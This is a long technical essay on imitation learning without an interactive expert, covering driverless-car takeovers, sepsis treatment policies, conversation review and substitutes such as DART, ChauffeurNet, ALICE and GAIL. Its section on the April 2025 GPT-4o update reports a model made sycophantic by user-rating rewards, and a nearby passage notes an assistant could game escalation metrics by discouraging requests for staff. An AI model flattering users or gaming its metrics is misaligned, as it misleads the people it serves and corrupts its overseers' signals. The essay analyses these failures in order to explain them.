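When a safety driver takes over on a public road, the car can record the driver's actions, as in HG-DAgger, but the seconds before the takeover get no labels.

Takeovers over-represent situations that look dangerous. If a car brakes for no reason and quickly recovers, the driver may do nothing, so the error gets no correction. Drivers also take over as a precaution, and then nobody knows whether the car would have handled the situation. Waymo argues that human supervision can hide new situations because people "might unconsciously smooth over" them. This is plausible, since a takeover ends the learner's run, but Waymo gives no data on how often people do this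 and has a commercial interest in promoting driverless operation.

A disengagement report contains less information than a takeover recording because it flags an event without giving the right action at each step. California used to require companies testing autonomous vehicles to report every time the autonomous mode switched off, including for routine reasons. The DMV removed the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

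The new rules the state adopted on 28 April 2026 require companies to report a test driver's takeover only when the driver takes over because a malfunction or degraded performance prevents the system from driving reliably. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, companies must also report hard braking, collisions and immobilised vehicles. The DMV receives operating data monthly or quarterly, far too late to correct a particular run.

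The change makes the reports more useful to a regulator, but biases them towards severe cases. Someone training a policy also needs the mild cases, because a small correction a few seconds earlier may prevent a severe one. Companies can still collect the mild cases in their own logs.

### Advice from a distance

A driverless car has no one on board to take over, but it can ask remote staff for help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these staff, and his office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The staff generally give advice and do not steer, brake or accelerate. For example, the trucking company Aurora explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely.

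Some robotaxi companies let remote staff move a car, within limits. Tesla's staff can drive one remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Wempe's letter for Motional, another of the seven companies, describes a typical request. A car is blocked at a pick-up point, stops and sends a proposed plan to a remote agent. The agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the obstruction. If the stop lasts a minute, the agent's answer provides one label, for the choice of plan, whereas DAgger would collect 600 labels.

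Part of the delay comes from the network. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 20 metres per second, a car would travel six metres while a signal went to a US centre and back, excluding the agent's thinking time. Motional avoids this problem because its cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they send a request. The agents' answers therefore show how to get out of a difficult position, but not how to avoid it. They could still help with the inertia problem, because an agent who approves a plan to move off is labelling a state from which Codevilla and colleagues' cars often failed to start.

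Remote advice is biased towards difficulties that the car detects. If a car assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, it sends no request for help. The staff also can't watch every car, since Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. That amounts to 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 6% of the estimated 200,000 hours of driving.

The advice can also be wrong. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. If such an answer entered the training data without review, the learner could copy the mistake. Outsiders cannot estimate how many answers the seven companies collect, because none of them disclosed how often staff help their cars.

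### What operators disclose about training

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the closest public description of a DAgger-like process on real roads. A program called the Critic searches recordings of driverless operation for poor driving. Waymo then generates better behaviour for those situations, trains the driving model on it and tests the result in simulation. The company releases the new version only if it passes a safety review. As in DAgger, the learner's own driving determines which situations receive new labels, but a person does not have to label each one.

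Waymo describes these steps but does not explain how it generates the better behaviour or how often that behaviour is wrong. The Critic and the driving model are both adapted from the same large model, so they may have the same weaknesses. Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". In its 2026 account, Waymo adds that rider feedback also helps identify problems, and that automatic labelling programs sort the data before retraining.

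Waymo says its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers do. Even if that is true, the figure reflects the whole system, including its sensors, maps and separate safety checks, so we cannot tell from it how much the corrections contribute. Waymo also says that no amount of simulation, manual driving or testing with a safety driver can replace driverless experience, but it reports no experiment comparing them.

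Motional is more specific about human feedback. Wempe writes that plans reviewed by its remote staff "can become high-confidence training data", but does not say how many have. He reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote requests in 2022 and now account for about 6%. That share could have fallen partly because other requests became more common. Wempe attributes the drop to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance, but does not say whether training on the staff's answers produced those improvements.

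Other companies mainly describe reviewing the records. Aurora uses recorded sessions to improve its products and internal policies. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, turns badly handled requests into simulations, but uses them to train its remote staff. A company could measure what the answers contribute by training one policy with them and another without, then comparing how often each needs help on the same routes. Neither Waymo nor Motional reports such a comparison.

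## Medicine, conversation and other systems that serve people

On a public road, a safety driver can let an unfinished policy drive and take the wheel when it goes wrong. Medicine has no close equivalent, because a wrong dose may be in the patient's body long before its effects appear. Chatbots are easier to try out, and a new version can reach millions of people within days, but nobody reads most of the conversations. Both fields have plenty of experts, but they can seldom do what DAgger requires, which is to give the correct action for each situation the learner's own policy reaches.

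### Treatment advice from hospital records

Much of the research on treatment advice concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis can cause low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). Researchers often divide a patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour blocks, and the policy chooses a dose of each treatment for every block.

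The amount of labelling would be manageable. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) analysed records in which the average stay contained 13 such decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians given difficult written cases took a median of 106 seconds per decision. At that speed, a physician could label an average stay in about 23 minutes.

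The harder problem is that the learner isn't allowed to treat patients. DAgger would require letting it do so, badly at first, and then asking a physician what each patient should have received. Jeter, Josef and colleagues call trial and error on real patients "patently unethical" in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Physicians can label the states in existing records, but those states resulted from physicians' treatment rather than the learner's. If a learner tended to give too little fluid, its patients would soon be in a condition that competent care normally prevents, and the records would contain few patients like them.

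Outcomes also come late. In the data that Gottesman and colleagues used, a stay could include up to 20 decisions, but the only outcome was whether the patient survived. If a patient dies after 13 decisions, the record doesn't show which of them, if any, was wrong. Blood pressure responds sooner, but reaching a short-term target may do little for survival. Unlike a driver, who sees almost at once whether steering back towards the lane centre worked, a physician may never find out whether another dose would have been better.

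### What the physician saw

A hidden confounder is a factor that influences both the expert's action and the outcome but is missing from the learner's data. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists reasons for such gaps, including privacy rules and incomplete recording of what the expert knew. In sepsis care, the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* mentions clinical gestalt, a physician's overall impression of the patient.

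Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but physicians at the bedside can see that 100 are gravely ill and 100 only mildly ill. A drug lowers the risk of death from 60% to 40% for the gravely ill patients and raises it from 10% to 20% for the mildly ill ones. The physicians give it to all the gravely ill patients and no others. In the records, 40% of treated patients died, compared with 10% of untreated patients.

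| Policy | Deaths among 100 grave patients | Deaths among 100 mild patients | Overall mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Treat half of all patients at random | 50 | 15 | 32.5% |
| Treat nobody | 60 | 10 | 35% |
| Treat everybody | 40 | 20 | 30% |

Behaviour cloning learns that physicians treat half of the patients with this record, but not which half. If the cloned policy reproduces that frequency, 32.5% of its patients die. A learner that compares outcomes does even worse, because it finds that mortality was four times as high with the drug and so treats nobody. The best policy for a learner that sees only the record is to treat everybody, but the records contain no evidence of this.

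More records would not correct the error, because the two death rates would still be 40% and 10% with 200 million patients. The same records could come from a hospital where all the patients are equally ill, physicians choose by tossing a coin, and the drug itself raises mortality from 10% to 40%. The right policy there would be to treat nobody, the opposite of the right policy at the first hospital. The learner cannot determine from the records which hospital it is in.

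Commercial records can mislead in the same way. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a learner may conclude that higher prices always increase sales.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example from driving. Drones film cars from above and record their positions and speeds, but not the tail lights of the car in front. In a simplified model where every variable has two values, the driver sees the light and always earns a reward of 1. A policy that perfectly copies the recorded behaviour earns 0.5 on average, the same as guessing.

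Zhang and colleagues also prove that copying is safe if the learner observes everything the expert's action depends on. It can also be safe when the learner can't observe something, for example if the tail light affects the driver's choice but not the reward. However, Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every confounder, so researchers have to judge this from their knowledge of the disease.

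Expert queries only partly solve the problem. A physician at the bedside would recommend the drug for severely ill patients and not for mildly ill ones, but the learner would still receive identical records with opposite labels. Queries help more when the missing information emerges later, for instance because the mildly ill patients soon improve.

Swamy (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, proves that in such cases a policy that learns from its own runs has an advantage over one that learns from fixed records. In the hospital example, an entry showing that a patient received the drug reliably indicates that a physician thought the patient gravely ill. A cloned policy that gave the drug by chance would later treat its own entry as a physician's judgement, and might continue the drug. DAgger would collect a physician's correction for that state. Shao, Kleine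 Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, agree that querying an expert can deal with hidden confounders, but consider an interactive expert unrealistic in many fields.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented a much-discussed system in 2018. The AI Clinician does not simply copy physicians. It applies reinforcement learning to records of the treatments they gave and what happened afterwards:

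1. Assign each four-hour block of patient data to one of 750 states.
2. Divide the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
3. Estimate from the records how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.
4. Compute the policy with the highest expected return, where survival for 90 days counts as +100 and death as −100.

Since the program had never treated anyone, the researchers had to estimate how its patients would have fared. They used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to real patients whose treatment matched the program's policy. In the basic version, a patient's weight is

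w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ),

where π is the program's probability of choosing the treatment that the patient received at step t, and b is the physicians' probability. Suppose the program always recommends a single treatment and physicians choose it half the time. A patient who received it at all three steps of a short stay has a weight of 8. A patient who received anything else at any step has a weight of zero. By this kind of estimate, the AI Clinician's policy was better than the physicians' own.

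Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, had already shown how such estimates can mislead. They trained a similar policy and found that on average only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 decisions instead of 13, because a longer stay has more chances for a mismatch between physician and policy. Even if physicians chose the recommended treatment 70% of the time, independently at each step, only about 1% of 13-decision stays would match throughout. With one estimator, a policy of never treating anyone seemed to perform best, because only patients well enough to need no treatment matched it.

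Jeter and colleagues noticed a similar result in the AI Clinician's evaluation, where giving no drugs usually scored higher than the physicians' treatment. They argue that the evaluation method gives almost no weight to a difficult patient if the program recommends something very different from what that patient received, so the hardest cases barely affect the program's score. They also object to the four-hour blocks. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one block after a vasopressor, so the summary may show normal pressure in a patient who received the drug. They rebuilt the system with data from 5,366 patients and showed one whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while the program recommended no treatment.

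In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply that the reconstruction used a different model and different patients, so one patient's chart is not evidence about the original. They accept that the estimate for giving no drugs counts only the healthiest patients, but deny that their own policy benefits from this, because it recommends more vasopressors than physicians gave. They also limited the program to fairly common treatments. In 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommends. They describe the system as a proof of concept that is far from ready for clinical use.

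The reply deals well with the reconstruction and with the crudest form of the bias. It does not show that the patients given weight in the estimate resemble the others, and only a prospective trial could do that. The original paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients who received close to the recommended doses. But Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so many policies look good on this test.

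Later work has the same difficulties. A 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients projected that a learned policy for starting vasopressin, a vasopressor, would reduce the odds of death by 19%. *ABC'S of AI*, a commentary on that study, explains the result's sensitivity to hidden confounding with an E-value of 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor could account for the whole effect if it made both the treatment and death about 1.46 times as likely. In the example of the 200 patients, grave illness made death six times as likely without the drug.

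*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* supports the objection to fixed time blocks. It found in a simulated trial that policies trained on such blocks adapt poorly when the time between decisions varies, and that retrospective evaluation with the same blocks cannot detect this problem.

A good average can also hide poor advice for difficult patients. Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated another sepsis program on the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that it did better than the physicians overall. For patients whose plausible treatments varied widely, the estimate was significantly less favourable and put the program slightly behind the physicians, though it was too uncertain to establish which was better.

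### Whose answer is the label?

DAgger's proof treats the expert as a fixed rule, but physicians often disagree. In a second part of their study, Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. A panel of five specialists had given its highest rating to between one and four of the treatments in each case. Without advice from the program, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, and together they picked an average of 7.7 different treatments per case.

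If each physician labeled states for a dataset, the same state could receive seven or eight different answers. The learner might copy the most common answer, which may not be the best. A panel can agree on one answer, but then several specialists have to judge every state.

### Reviewing a conversation

Some of these obstacles do not arise with text. A reviewer can read a transcript without time pressure and write the reply the assistant should have given, which avoids the problems of steering a car that does not respond.

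For a single reply, this is a complete expert query. The state is the conversation so far, including any mistakes the assistant has made, and the expert's action is the reviewer's text. The developers add the pair to the training data, retrain the model and release it. The new version's conversations then provide states for the next round.

Suppose a user asks whether two painkillers are safe together. The assistant says yes without asking about other medicines, and the user writes "thanks". A pharmacist later reviews the transcript and labels the assistant's turn with the question it should have asked. That question would have changed the user's next message, but the label is still valid, because DAgger never carries out the expert's action either.

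Correcting the rest of the conversation is harder because nobody knows how the user would have answered the pharmacist's question. If the question replaced the assistant's reply, the user's "thanks" would follow a question about medicines, and the assistant would train on a conversation that makes no sense. Any label for a later reply therefore has to continue the original conversation, with the assistant's reply left in place. The pharmacist also cannot check whether the user would have understood the question. The data will include conversations that continue after the question only when a new version of the assistant asks it.

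Reviewers can read only a tiny share of conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If each of them had one conversation a week, 1,000 reviewers spending five minutes on each transcript could read 480,000 conversations in a 40-hour week, or about one in a thousand.

DAgger can work with a random sample, but rare faults will seldom appear in it. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would turn up about five times a week. Reviewing conversations that users complain about would find more faults, but would miss faults that users like. If reviewers may read only the conversations of people who consent, they may also see too few about illness, debt or other sensitive matters.

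The reviewer may also know less than the person in the conversation. In the hospital example, the expert saw things that were missing from the record. A reviewer has only the transcript, and cannot see that a user who wrote "I'm fine" was crying. Reviewers will disagree, as physicians do, and even two who agree about the substance may word their replies very differently.

### Signals that are easier to collect

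Developers can also learn from signals that take less work than writing a better reply.

| Signal | What it tells the learner | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's action label | What to do in this state | Experts disagree, or rely on information the learner lacks |
| User's rating | Whether the user liked the reply | Users may prefer agreement to accuracy, and those who rate may not be typical |
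| Professional's edit | What someone changed in a draft | The draft influences the editor, who may also leave an error because of haste |
| Escalation to staff | That the user or the assistant wanted a person to step in | The mistake may have come much earlier, and confident errors may never reach staff |
| Expert's grade | How good the reply was by a professional standard | The grader may overlook a fault, and a low grade does not supply a better reply |

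An action label is much more informative than a grade. In a sepsis case with 16 possible treatments, a label identifies one to give, while a failing grade rules out one and leaves 15. In conversation, the number of possible replies is far larger. With only grades, the learner has to find a better reply by trying different ones and comparing their scores, so developers typically use grades and ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning.

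Escalating a conversation to staff resembles a takeover in a car. The staff member's reply can serve as a label for the moment of the handover, but not for the turns that led to it. If escalations count as failures, the assistant could also improve its score by discouraging people from asking for staff.

A user's rating measures only the user's reaction, which may differ from what is good for the user. Suppose developers combine ratings with a main reward that measures accuracy and helpfulness. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings get 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66, but at 40% the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68.

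### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's training starts with ideal responses written by people or existing models, and continues with reinforcement learning from several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions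 with ChatGPT develop over time. A user who enjoys hearing that a rash decision is brave may regret the decision a month later, and the rating won't reflect that regret.

This was OpenAI's early assessment, and it does not report a test that removed only the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. The episode is therefore good evidence that ratings can favour agreeable replies, but not that they caused the whole problem.

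The tests before release did not prevent it. Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small share of users given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were poorly suited to detecting a fault that the ratings had encouraged.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had in effect graded the model, which was a useful warning, but they had not provided the replies it should have written. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release based on such judgements even when the trial results look good.

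### Corrections made at work

Some professionals correct a machine's output as part of their job. A physician may adjust a suggested treatment, or a support agent may rewrite a draft before sending it. The expert is present, knows the case and is responsible for the result, so each correction takes little extra work. Unlike a reviewer of old transcripts, the professional can also see how the patient or customer responds.

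The sepsis experiment is evidence that such corrections can be valuable. Sivaraman and colleagues found that always following the program's single recommendation would have led to a top-rated treatment in 31.8% of decisions, whereas physicians who saw the recommendation and made up their own minds chose one in 56.3%. Physicians without advice chose one in 47.1%, and the improvement with advice was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, physicians who chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan, did much better than those who chose something further away.

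However, the advice also influenced the physicians. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions when they saw the recommendation, compared with 8.0% when they did not, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. About 70% of the agreements among physicians who saw the recommendation would therefore not have occurred without it. A developer who treated every agreement as an independent label would be training the program partly on its own recommendations.

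The experiment shows that professionals can improve a poor draft. It did not test whether later drafts get better, because the researchers did not retrain the program on the physicians' choices. Robotics offers more direct evidence that corrections improve the learner. In the road test, for example, a policy trained on takeovers made fewer errors than a cloned one.

A hospital could obtain more independent labels by hiding the advice in a random share of cases, as the experiment did for one case per physician. The patients' states would still result from decisions that physicians had approved. This is appropriate if a physician will always make the final decision, because the finished system will be used in those states. A program that later acted alone would reach other states, for which these corrections provide no labels.

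## What can replace the missing expert

When the learner reaches states missing from the recorded data and nobody is available to label them, engineers have four kinds of substitute. They can include recoveries in the demonstrations, use a simulator to get more out of old demonstrations, use a program to label states in place of the expert, or add a reward that marks some outcomes as bad. Each substitute removes some of DAgger's five conditions but adds a requirement of its own.

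### Shifting the camera image

The oldest substitute comes from ALVINN, the neural network that steered a van. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes how it learned while a person drove. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the camera never recorded the view from a misaligned van. Pomerleau's program made such views by shifting and rotating each camera image to create 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointing up to six degrees off line. The drifting car, 35 centimetres off centre and one degree off line, would be well within this range.

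Each new image also needed a steering direction. The program assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead, and calculated the steering that would bring the displaced van to the same point. If that point is 20 metres ahead and the van is half a metre too far to the right, the van needs a gentle left turn with a radius of about 400 metres.

The program trained on a store of 200 examples. In each cycle, 15 new ones (the camera image and its 14 copies) replaced old ones with similar steering directions, so a long straight road did not erase what the network had learned about bends. Training took about 50 cycles, or five minutes at 4 miles per hour. The network could then drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had never seen. *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1993)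 reports speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

Pomerleau gives no results for a network trained without the extra images, so it is unclear how much they helped. The images also did not stop the network from relying on misleading cues. After training on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network swerved from side to side when it drove in the opposite direction, because it had learned to steer by the ditch.

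The method depends on knowing the right correction in advance. Simple geometry gives the correction for steering on an open road, but it can't be used to predict how a driver would respond to a pedestrian. It is also much easier to shift an image of a flat road realistically than one full of other vehicles.

### Disturbing the expert

Engineers can also make the expert demonstrate the corrections. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstrations. If the noise turns the wheel slightly to the right, the driver sees the car drift and steers back. The driver also feels the car respond, which a person labeling a video does not. The learner trains on the driver's own commands, without the noise.

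The noise should produce errors like those the learner will make. DART estimates their size and direction in rounds:

1. Collect demonstrations with the current level of noise.
2. Train a policy on all the demonstrations so far.
3. In each state of some held-out demonstrations, subtract the expert's action from the policy's to get an error dₜ.
4. Compute the covariance matrix of the noise, Σ = (1/T) E[Σₜ dₜdₜᵀ], where the inner sum runs over the steps of a demonstration.
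5. Scale this matrix to match the error expected from the finished policy, and use the result in the next round.

With a single control, the matrix is the mean squared error. If the policy is wrong by 1 degree in half the states and by 3 degrees in the other half, the mean squared error is 5, and the noise has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 degrees. With several controls, the matrix also shows which errors tend to occur together.

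Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger on four simulated walking and running robots, with a program as the expert. DART matched DAgger on all four, while plain cloning did worse on two. On the most complex robot, a humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time because it retrained the policy less often. A version of DAgger that retrained as infrequently as DART did much worse. During data collection, the humanoid earned 5% less reward with DART than in the expert's undisturbed runs, and over 80% less with DAgger. For a physical robot, that difference could mean far fewer falls.

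The choice of noise mattered too. Noise of equal strength in every direction, which ignored the learner's errors, performed poorly.

In one test, four human experts taught a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle behind other groceries in a cupboard. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method, so every policy learned from 40. DART succeeded 79% of the time and plain cloning 49%. Doubling the variance of the noise reduced DART's success rate to 72%, possibly because the people found it too disruptive. The test did not include DAgger, which did worse than plain demonstrations in the earlier robot-arm study when people supplied the labels. That study used a different task, so the two results cannot be used to rank the three methods.

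DART also draws fresh noise at each step, while many real errors persist in the same direction. A policy that always steers one degree too far to the right has the same mean squared error as one that errs by one degree to either side at random, but over 100 steps its errors add up to about ten times the typical total of the random ones. DART's noise may therefore not push the expert as far off course as a consistently biased learner would go.

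The expert must also be able to work safely under disturbance. Random steering errors may be acceptable on a test track but not in city traffic. Laskey and colleagues note that noise does not help if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data, a case where plain cloning already works.

### Synthetic mistakes with penalties

*ChauffeurNet* applied a method similar to ALVINN's to city driving. Its network receives a drawing of the road from above instead of camera images, and predicts the car's path for the next two seconds. A separate program makes the drawing from the sensor data, showing other road users as boxes. Moving the car in such a drawing is much easier than altering a camera image realistically.

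The researchers had about 60 days of continuous human driving. To create a mistake, they took a short stretch of a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre forwards or backwards and to either side, and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve from the original start, through the displaced point, to the original end. The second half of the curve provides the correction. They discarded curves that were too sharp, and gave the altered examples a tenth of the normal weight so that the network would not learn to swerve.

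On some of these curves, the car hits another car or leaves the road. The researchers kept these examples and added penalties to the training loss. One penalty measures how much the car's predicted position overlaps with other road users, and another measures how much of the car would be off the road. On ordinary recordings, these penalties have little effect once the network imitates well, because the human drivers did not crash. The altered examples include crashes, so the penalties can teach the network to avoid them. In the final version, the researchers also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, which gave the penalties more influence.

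They tested each version in 20 simulated situations of each type.

| Version | Returning to the lane from a displaced start | Passing a parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Never succeeded | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck |
| With synthetic mistakes | Succeeded in the slower half of tests | Hit it about half the time |
| With mistakes and penalties | Succeeded in the slower half of tests | Hit it about half the time |
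| The same, imitation loss halved | Always succeeded | Hit it about half the time |
| The same, imitation loss off for half the examples | Always succeeded | Hit it in 10% of tests |

The test of returning to the lane closely resembled the synthetic training examples, so success there is less surprising than success with the parked car. In some parked-car tests, the car approached so fast that a collision may have been unavoidable. When the final version came up behind a much slower car, it tried to overtake and grazed the edge of the road in two of 20 tests.

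That version also drove a real car, which stopped at stop signs and made turns. But according to the paper, it is not yet fully competitive with conventional planning programs, and the paper does not compare it with DAgger. The method's main new assumption is that a smooth curve back to the original path is the right correction. This is reasonable in an empty lane but may be wrong when a cyclist is alongside, and then the network depends on the penalties.

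### Consulting the nearest demonstrations

*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to get more from ordinary recordings, without adding anything to them, by keeping them available while the policy acts. For each new state, the program finds the most similar recorded states. A network then predicts an action from each one, using the recorded state, the expert's action there and the difference from the current state. The program combines these predictions into a single action.

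For example, if the car is 30 centimetres off centre and the closest recordings are at 10 and 20 centimetres, the network can use what it has learned about how steering changes with position to choose how to steer. Combining several predictions also makes the policy change more smoothly between states. Pfeifer and colleagues report improvements of 15 to 46% over standard cloning on simulated control and robot manipulation tasks.

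The method needs no expert, simulator or reward, but it needs recordings close enough to the current state to be informative. It would not help in the two-system example from Simchowitz and colleagues, where the demonstrations near the target contain no deviations to learn from.

### Reweighting old demonstrations

With a simulator, engineers can find out which states the learner reaches. ALICE, the family of methods from *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, uses this to decide which recorded examples matter most. Its simplest version multiplies the loss on each recorded state s by

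w(s) = (learner's frequency of s) / (expert's frequency of s).

Suppose there are only two states, "centre of the lane" and "near the edge". The expert spends 99% of the time in the centre and 1% near the edge, while a cloned learner spends 80% in the centre and 20% near the edge. The weights are 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.81 for the centre and 0.20/0.01 = 20 for the edge. Now suppose the learner, whose model is limited, has to choose between two policies.

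| Policy | Error in the centre | Error near the edge | Average error, expert's states | Average error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 50% | 1.5% | 10.8% |
| B | 3% | 5% | 3.0% | 3.4% |

Cloning chooses A because it is better on the expert's states, while ALICE chooses B for its lower error on the learner's states. Policy B will probably spend less time near the edge, so the program runs it in the simulator, calculates new weights and trains again. If B is near the edge 5% of the time, the weight there falls to 5. The average errors on B's states are then 3.5% for A and 3.1% for B, so ALICE still chooses B. DAgger uses the same loop, but it collects new answers from the expert, whereas ALICE reweights the old ones.

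In practice, the program has to estimate the frequencies. If e is the learner's reweighted error and γ is the error in the estimated weights, the guarantee becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT(e + γ).

With T = 100, u = 2 and e = 0.001, perfect weights would limit the extra cost to 0.2, the same as for DAgger. With γ = 0.01, the limit rises to 2.2, so poor estimates can cancel most of the advantage. The paper suggests raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 to limit the influence of a few rare examples. A power of 0.5 would reduce a weight of 20 to about 4.5.

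Another version trains the learner to reach the same next states as the expert instead of copying its actions. It can work without full coverage, but only if the learner can always return to the expert's distribution of states within one step. A car that has drifted a few centimetres might manage this, but one on the wrong side of a barrier could not.

The paper's main experiments provide little evidence about how well ALICE works, because the benchmarks were too easy for plain cloning.

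### Learning to drive like the recordings

Adversarial imitation also combines old demonstrations with a simulator. In its best-known form, GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), a second network called the discriminator rewards the learner for behaviour it cannot distinguish from the expert's.

Suppose a particular combination of state and action makes up a share a of the learner's driving and a share b of human driving. The discriminator's best estimate of the probability that an example came from the learner is

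D = a/(a + b).

D is 0.8 if the combination is four times as common in the learner's driving as in human driving, and 0.2 if the reverse is true. The learner tries to keep D low over the whole run. D/(1 − D) equals a/b, so the discriminator estimates almost the same ratio as ALICE, but GAIL uses it as a reward instead of a weight.

In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues applied GAIL to motorway driving to create realistic traffic for testing autonomous cars. The data came from 45 minutes of traffic on a 640-metre stretch of motorway in Los Angeles. In the simulator, the learner controlled one car's acceleration and turn rate while the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

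Cloned policies stayed close to the human paths at first, but their errors accumulated. GAIL's policies collided and left the road less often. The best GAIL policy still collided about as often as a rule-based driver designed never to collide. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest this may be because the recorded cars could not fully react to it.

A new form of covariate shift appeared when Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the policy to drive many cars at once. The policy had learned to drive among recorded humans but now drove among copies of itself, and its performance fell rapidly as their number grew. Training up to 100 cars together made the decline much slower. Adding penalties for collisions, leaving the road and hard braking reduced all three, so resemblance to human driving was not enough by itself. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning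 Era*, describe many later variations on GAIL that try to overcome its difficulties. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not test DAgger because they assumed that no expert was available.

### Where the expert never went

ALICE and GAIL both depend on the expert having visited the states the learner reaches. ALICE has no recorded action to reweight in states the expert never visited.

In GAIL, b is zero for every action in such a state, so a well-trained discriminator gives D = 1 whether the learner steers back or drives off the road. The learner may still discover a way back by trial and error, because familiar states later in the run bring a better reward. But it cannot learn which way back a human would choose, or what a human would do if a quick return were impossible. For example, if the recordings never show a car that has spun round on a motorway, the learner cannot find out from them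 whether to wait, turn round or pull over, although an expert could answer at once.

### A planner as the expert

Yin and colleagues kept DAgger but replaced the human expert with a planning program. Their simulator replays a recording of real traffic, with the learner driving one of the cars. The other cars repeat their recorded movements, so the planner has access to their future positions.

The planner starts from a reference path through the junction and considers nine levels of braking and acceleration at each step. It penalizes abrupt changes of speed, fast cornering and departures from a desired speed, and gives any collision an infinite penalty. A search method, A*, then looks for the sequence with the lowest total penalty. The learner's car may be beside the reference path, so the program finally shifts the plan to start from the car and gradually rejoin the path.

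Two methods were used to choose which states to label. One selected the moments before a crash. The other used a discriminator, as GAIL does, to find the moment in each run when the learner's driving looked least like the expert's. The discriminator can catch an early mistake that leads to a crash much later.

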